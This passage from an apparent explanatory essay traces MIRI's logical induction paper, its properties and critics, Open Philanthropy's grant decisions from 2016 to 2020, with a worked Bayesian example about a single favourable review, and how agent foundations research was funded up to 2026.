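Logical inductors are also well calibrated. Among the statements priced at about 0.80, the proportion that are true approaches about 80 per cent if it converges, though it may not. Suppose ten statements are true if one distant digit of pi is even, the next hundred if another digit is even, and the next thousand if a third is even. The proportion that are true then keeps swinging, as with the coin tosses in *Asymptotic Convergence*, but a logical inductor's prices still approach 0.50 if the digits are as unpredictable as they seem.

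Since a logical inductor is a computer program, some of the statements it prices are about its own prices. One example is "the price of this statement on day n is below 0.50". If the price is below 0.50, the statement is true and each share is worth $1. Otherwise, the shares are worth nothing. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 0.50, no price would work. When orders instead change continuously with the price, the price settles so close to 0.50 that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on.

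A logical inductor also comes to trust its later probabilities. Very roughly, conditional on its later being at least 95 per cent confident of a statement, it gives that statement a probability of at least 95 per cent. This bears on Vingean reflection, the last topic of the agent foundations agenda. A logical inductor based on Peano arithmetic becomes nearly certain that no proof of a contradiction exists below any length a program can specify, but it never becomes certain that arithmetic is consistent. MIRI had been looking for a weaker kind of trust like this, but the agenda also requires trust in a different and more capable successor, and this result covers only the same reasoner at a later date.

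### The objections of 2016

The paper answers one of the reviewers' complaints well. An external reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* could not see why its requirements were the right ones. Those requirements now follow from the criterion, along with many others, and the criterion has its own rationale. MIRI drew up the list of 17 properties itself but did not invent most of them, so it is less likely to have chosen them to fit the result. Another reviewer had asked for a case in which the algorithm gave sensible probabilities and earlier methods did not. The slow program is such a case, but it illustrates a theorem about the long run and includes no figures from an actual calculation.

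The mathematics is also harder to dismiss as easy. The paper runs to more than 120 pages, and its central construction required much more than a routine argument. Garrabrant and colleagues do acknowledge a "heavy resemblance" to a 2012 learning algorithm by Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock that also used prediction markets.

Other objections still apply, and the paper makes some of them more exact. The algorithm is still far too slow to use. One reviewer had suspected that anyone who stopped the *Inductive Coherence* program early could not tell how far its estimate was from the final value. This is provably true of logical inductors. Suppose a program could compute, for every theorem, a day after which the theorem's price would stay within any given distance of 1. One could then test any statement by searching for a proof while checking whether its price stayed that close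 to 1 after the computed day. If the statement were a theorem, the search would eventually find a proof. If it were not, its price would end below 1, so it would eventually fail the check for some distance. The test would always tell theorems from non-theorems, which no program can do.

An advisor had also worried that a reasoner might meet MIRI's requirements and still be certain of things it had not proved. This is still possible with logical inductors. Setting all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 to zero leaves it a logical inductor, because a mistake on one day gives no trader an unlimited profit. The criterion therefore guarantees nothing about the prices on any particular day.

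The result also does not specify how an agent should act. Nobody can direct the algorithm to concentrate on one question, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Nor is the algorithm guaranteed to give sensible answers about what would follow if something false were true. Decision theory needs such answers for the actions that a program does not take. Garrabrant and colleagues list both problems as open.

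The advisors' largest doubt was whether any of this would matter if advanced AI came from deep learning. MIRI answered with an analogy to Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which it credited with giving rise to practical methods that combine the advice of many predictors. It hoped logical induction would likewise lead to practical methods for reasoning about logic. MIRI also suggested a use in teaching AI systems what people want. A system that watches someone make a losing chess move needs to model people as not having worked out all the consequences of their beliefs, or it may conclude that the person wanted to lose. These are reasonable hopes, but whether a practical version would work was, in the paper's words, "an empirical question". The advisors had no more evidence than before about whether such theory would be useful for neural networks.

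### Reception and later use

Mathematicians discussed the paper well before the favourable review of 2017. Yuan wrote on the n-Category Café, a group blog on mathematics, physics and philosophy, that he was excited by the ideas and hoped they would get more attention from mathematicians. He speculated that they might clarify the informal probabilistic arguments mathematicians use for and against conjectures.

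David Corfield, who had written about degrees of belief in mathematics, was more doubtful in the comments. He was interested in how a mathematician forms a reasoned belief in a particular conjecture, and he expected little help with that from logical induction. Much of that reasoning depends on analogy. He quoted John Morgan's account of how experts came to believe the Poincaré conjecture after William Thurston's work on a broader conjecture, even though Thurston's work had no direct bearing on the Poincaré conjecture.

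Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the paper's authors, replied that a logical inductor would learn any analogy that one could express as two efficiently generated lists of statements whose truth values usually matched. Mike Shulman, another commenter, was not sure that many real analogies took that form, and Benson-Tilsen agreed. Benson-Tilsen added that if mathematicians follow some procedure for making good guesses, an efficient trader could presumably follow it too, and the prices would have to become at least as accurate. That is right, but it again concerns the long run, while Corfield was asking about a single conjecture now. Yuan thought the two were asking different questions, since the paper was about how an ideal reasoner with limited computing power ought to think, and how people actually think was more a matter for cognitive science.

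In July 2017, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* restated the main properties and referred readers elsewhere for the proofs. Researchers were still citing the result in 2026, for example in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, mentions it when discussing programs that play games such as the prisoner's dilemma by trying to prove things about each other. One of these, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. Such a program either finds the proof within its time limit or does not, and it cannot treat cooperation as merely likely. The paper offers logical induction as "one answer" to how an agent could assign probabilities in that position.

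## The $3.75 million grant of 2017 and what followed

Daniel Dewey still had doubts about MIRI's research after the logical induction paper. In a 2017 essay, he gave rough estimates of how likely highly reliable agent design, the part of MIRI's agenda that includes logical uncertainty, was to be useful. He gave it about a 25 per cent chance of applying to early advanced AI systems. He thought it had about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping people build safe systems in time if the research matured and they did relatively little other work on alignment. He lowered this to about 10 per cent to account for the other alignment research that people were likely to do, and he considered the lower figure the relevant one for funding.

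### Dewey's doubts and his case for some funding

Dewey accepted much of MIRI's argument. He agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying, and that some mistakes in designing an advanced AI system would be catastrophic. He also thought that basic science that started from a sense of confusion had an outstanding record, as with Maxwell and Turing.

Dewey doubted that this kind of theory would describe the machines people actually built. He knew of no one who had used a complete set of axioms for reasoning to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. The nearest candidates were Solomonoff's ideal predictor and AIXI, Marcus Hutter's extension of it to an agent that chooses actions. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but he thought this was a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI had in mind.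 In theory, someone might describe a neural network that predicts its next input as an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor, but that description might not help anyone understand how the network worked or how it might fail.

Dewey was also troubled that so few AI researchers strongly supported the work, because he expected a reasonable number of them to recognise good basic science even when it was not to their taste. He did not think misunderstanding was enough to explain the lack of interest, since the 2016 reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately. He gave the most weight to the technical advisors' views, because he had talked with them at length and thought them among the best-qualified outsiders.

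Dewey gave a counterexample to his own argument. He was pretty sure that MIRI's decision theory was a very significant step forward for philosophy, mostly because of conversations with the very few philosophers he knew of who had evaluated it seriously. Yet few professional philosophers had taken it up, which he attributed to social dynamics and poor communication. He knew of no similar group of AI researchers who had studied highly reliable agent design closely and come away impressed, so he did not make the same allowance for it. He was unsure how many such researchers it would take to change his mind, and said it would depend on who they were and why they were interested.

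Dewey's last reason was that he preferred another approach, which he called "learning to reason from humans" and based heavily on Christiano's writing. Designers would train a system to reason in steps that match human demonstrations or that people approve of. The system could then reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorsed. The system would not need a perfect model of human wishes. Christiano argued that even a vague understanding of people is enough to guess that they would not approve of being killed. He also argued that a system with roughly the right idea would ask its user what to do and so correct its remaining errors.

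Dewey was about 75 per cent confident that this kind of research was more promising than MIRI's. He admitted that his arguments were loose and that researchers had done little work on the approach. Making a very powerful system safe might be much harder with learned rules than with formally specified ones. Parts of MIRI's agenda, possibly including logical uncertainty, might also prove necessary for reliability.

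Soares called Dewey's account of MIRI's reasoning a decent summary but wanted less emphasis on unforeseen dangers. He worried about early design choices that seem small but later make a system very hard to align. He compared them to the decision in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Decades later, that choice was still a major source of security flaws. Soares also thought AIXI was a poor test of whether theory helps, since it mostly combined ideas that AI researchers already used. He preferred the examples of Shannon, Turing and Bayes, and hoped that a theory of logical uncertainty would be useful in the way Bayesian justifications are in machine learning. This is a more modest hope than fully describing how an advanced system reasons, and it is closer to the benefit Dewey had already credited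 to AIXI.

Dewey nevertheless wanted somebody to fund the research. He thought MIRI's staff were thoughtful and had a good record on AI risk, and that it would be a mistake to put the chance that they were closer to the truth than he was as low as 1 per cent. Other funders and researchers were likely to neglect the work, and MIRI could use more money immediately, without taking up as much of Open Philanthropy's staff time as most technical safety projects did. But the research attracted few AI researchers, and Dewey expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's safety funding to come from bringing such people into the field. He concluded that MIRI was about the right size and was "ambivalent" about paying for it to do more of this research. Colleagues, advisors and MIRI's staff had disagreed with parts of his draft, and he thought some of his estimates were very likely wrong, though he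 did not know which.

### The October 2017 decision

That October, Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years, renewing its support sooner than it had expected. One of its two main reasons was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety, was rated "outstanding" by at least one of its close advisors, and was generally regarded as outstanding in machine learning. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody who met these criteria comparably well and was comparably excited about MIRI's technical research. Dewey had found that MIRI lacked this sort of advocate.

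The second reason for the increase was a change in Open Philanthropy's other grants, not MIRI's mathematics. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had made few grants in AI safety and worried that a large one would look like a strong endorsement. It had since recommended several more, so a large grant to MIRI would stand out less.

MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explained that $1.25 million a year was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend in 2018–2020. Open Philanthropy usually avoided providing more than half of an organisation's money, so that the organisation did not come to depend on it. MIRI therefore had to show that it could raise the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy was open to giving more if MIRI could use the money well and find additional outside support.

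In 2016 Open Philanthropy had declined to give MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years. Fourteen months later it granted $1.25 million a year for three years, $750,000 more in total. After weighing its advisors' opinions and arguments, it was still "skeptical of the value of MIRI's research", but it had become more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how different it was from other safety work. Open Philanthropy said it would not generally make a comparable grant to a lab because of one such review alone, but here the review added to what it already valued in MIRI, including its thoughtfulness and its history in the field.

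Open Philanthropy published neither the reviewer's name nor the text of the review, and it did not say how many people it had asked about logical induction or what the others thought. Readers therefore could not check the 2017 praise against the papers, as they could the complaints published in 2016. Without the text, it's also unclear whether the reviewer admired logical induction as mathematics or expected it to make AI systems safer, which the 2016 review had treated as separate questions.

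### What one enthusiast can show

The missing number of reviewers matters more than it may seem to. The following figures are invented. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that some research is valuable. Suppose also that a qualified reviewer would be enthusiastic 30 per cent of the time if it is valuable and 10 per cent of the time if it isn't. The funder asks one reviewer, who is enthusiastic. The chance that the research is valuable rises to

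(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.25.

Now suppose the funder asks ten reviewers and reports only that at least one was enthusiastic. If the reviewers judge independently, this happens with probability 1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 0.97 when the research is valuable. But it also happens with probability 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65 when it isn't, because ten people offer many chances for an unusual opinion. The result is

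(0.10 × 0.97) / (0.10 × 0.97 + 0.90 × 0.65) ≈ 0.14.

The same glowing review is much weaker evidence when nobody knows how many other reviews there were. If the funder knew that the other nine reviewers had all been unenthusiastic, the chance should fall to about 3 per cent, below its starting value.

The three qualities that Open Philanthropy listed are best understood as reasons to trust this reviewer more than a typical one. If an outstanding researcher would be enthusiastic about worthless work only 3 per cent of the time, a single favourable review would raise the chance that the work has value from 10 per cent to about 53 per cent. Technical ability probably makes a reviewer less likely to be impressed by weak mathematics. An interest in AI safety is harder to weigh, because it helps a reviewer understand what the work is for but may also make them more sympathetic to anyone trying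 to solve the problem.

A funder could reasonably support the research at any of the more hopeful estimates. Suppose, again with an invented number, that valuable research would do 20 times as much good as the next-best use of the money, and that otherwise the grant would achieve nothing. The grant is then worth making if the chance of success is above 5 per cent. Dewey's 10 per cent would justify it even without the outside review. Karnofsky's old objection to donations justified by a tiny chance of an enormous benefit applies less here, because 10 per cent is not tiny.

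Neglect makes a high multiple believable, because if few other people will fund or do the research, a grant is more likely to lead to work that would not otherwise happen. But the argument depends heavily on the figure of 20, which a reviewer of a mathematics paper cannot check. The argument also does not show how large the programme should be. Dewey accepted that the work was neglected and possibly valuable, but still thought MIRI was already big enough.

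The grant also settled a $1,000 bet at even odds between Lewis and the researcher Carl Shulman. Lewis had bet that Open Philanthropy would not come to evaluate MIRI more favourably. He conceded that he was "wiser, albeit poorer", and the money went to Shulman's chosen charity, MIRI. Lewis took some comfort in thinking that MIRI was doing better on a crucial problem than he had supposed. The bet was about Open Philanthropy's opinion, so Shulman would have won whether or not the 2017 reviewer was right.

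### Larger grants and less to review

MIRI was already changing direction when the money arrived. It said in its *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* that it was starting to explore new research directions while continuing with agent foundations. Open Philanthropy had made the grant largely because of logical induction, but the grant was for general support, so MIRI could spend it on quite different work.

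Soares (2018) outlined the new work in *2018 Update*. MIRI was writing software to test its ideas and looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the method by which neural networks learn through many small corrections. It hoped to find one that was equally general but produced systems people could understand and direct. Soares announced that most of MIRI's research would now be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside MIRI unless it decided to release them.

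One reason for the policy was that ideas about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares used interval arithmetic as an analogy for a result that would be safe to publish, because it calculates upper and lower limits for an answer, which makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster. Probability theory, by contrast, later helped people develop machine learning, and nobody could easily tell in advance which kind of result MIRI would find. Researchers also said they thought more freely in private, and MIRI did not want to spend time explaining half-formed ideas. Soares acknowledged that the policy would make it harder for prospective donors "to know whether our work is worth supporting".

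He wrote that machine learning researchers were not using logical induction and were not supposed to. He valued it because it provided a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims, which nobody could write down a few years earlier. He called this kind of progress "deconfusion". He added that anyone who was not excited about logical induction probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either. If he was right, an expert's enthusiasm for the published paper gave funders a little evidence about research they could not see, but they could not use it to judge whether that research was succeeding.

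Open Philanthropy increased its support anyway. In February 2019 it recommended another two-year grant, which it raised to a total of $2,652,500 that November. In 2020 it recommended a further $7,703,750. Both times it said that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before and that a committee's "aggregated judgments" had set the amount. It did not cite a new review of MIRI's research for either grant.

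Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes how a committee of staff and trusted outside advisors read and discussed material from several organisations. Each member then voted on how to divide a fixed budget among the organisations, with the option of saving some for later, and Open Philanthropy averaged the votes. It chose averaging over majority decisions to leave room for individual judgement. A member who thought MIRI deserved nothing could lower its grant but not block it, and one very enthusiastic member could raise it.

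Open Philanthropy introduced the committee partly because it found it hard to decide how much to grant these organisations and to understand each one well enough to oversee it. It also believed that individual donors sometimes overestimated the depth of its investigations. A donor who took the larger grants to MIRI as a sign of growing confidence in the mathematics would have made that kind of mistake. Open Philanthropy discontinued the committee in February 2022.

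The 2020 grant covered two years. MIRI (2020) calculated that, with the rest of the 2019 money, it would receive $4.38 million a year, three and a half times the annual amount of the 2017 grant. That annual income was about 60 per cent of MIRI's expected budget, more than the half that Open Philanthropy had aimed for in 2017. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, was originally to provide $1.46 million. Open Philanthropy later dropped its partnership with him, and other funders supplied the money. Good Ventures lists its own share as $6,243,750.

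By the end of that year, MIRI had lost confidence in the unpublished research. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He could not tell whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory. Some researchers left, and others tried to rescue parts of the work.

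MIRI had continued to publish some theory during this period. Garrabrant produced a new mathematical framework in which the boundary between an agent and its surroundings depends on how one chooses to divide up the situation. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel worked on how to reason when all of one's hypotheses may be false. But MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole, so readers could not use these papers to judge what most of the money funded.

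### Who pays for the work now

In 2024 MIRI made policy and communications its main focus and parted with its agent foundations team, which included Garrabrant. According to *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the leadership had considered keeping the team as an independent group under MIRI's legal and financial umbrella. In the comments below the newsletter, a staff member explained that MIRI's leaders had too little hope in agent foundations to want to keep supporting it themselves, but added that it was good the work existed. Open Philanthropy's advisors had doubted MIRI's agent foundations agenda eight years earlier.

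The researchers then had to find their own funding. Abram Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, reported in August that he had been out of a job for over a month and had not yet secured funding. Supporters set up the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), which applied on behalf of several former MIRI researchers to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a philanthropic funder of work on global catastrophic risks. A participant in the newsletter discussion said that AFFINE had received only relatively small amounts and that individuals would probably still have to apply separately.

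Money for AI safety in general was much easier to find by then. Manifund, in its table of AI safety funders, puts Coefficient Giving's donations to the field at $409 million in 2025 and expects $1 billion in 2026. SFF gave about $35 million in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) counted 89 organisations that SFF recommended that year, and reported that the fund often relies on regranting and expert panels to decide where its money goes.

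Governments have started to fund alignment research too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications for the first round of its Alignment Project, a £27 million programme with several partners. It assessed each application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60. A theorist whose work has no near-term use might score well on innovation and badly on actionability. The project is now closed to applications, and AISI thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it plans other academic grants.

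MIRI has since changed its focus. MIRI (2025) described one team that warns the public about superintelligence and another that works on how governments could halt its development, along with "a small amount" of technical alignment research. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025. Its median budget for 2026 was $8 million, including $2.3 million for "research", which was mostly governance work. It did not know how many of its past funders would support the new strategy, and in December 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years.

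MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported $1.8 million from about 350 donors and $1.6 million in matching money from SFF. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation had paid for most of the earlier grants, gave $10 million. His gift was larger than any single grant Open Philanthropy had made to MIRI. MIRI named Moskovitz himself as the donor, did not mention Coefficient Giving and did not explain his reasons. So little of MIRI's budget now goes to technical alignment that his gift is poor evidence of what he thinks of the mathematics.

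One MIRI employee, speaking personally in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. The employee also thought a large research effort in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, although it had produced essentially nothing.
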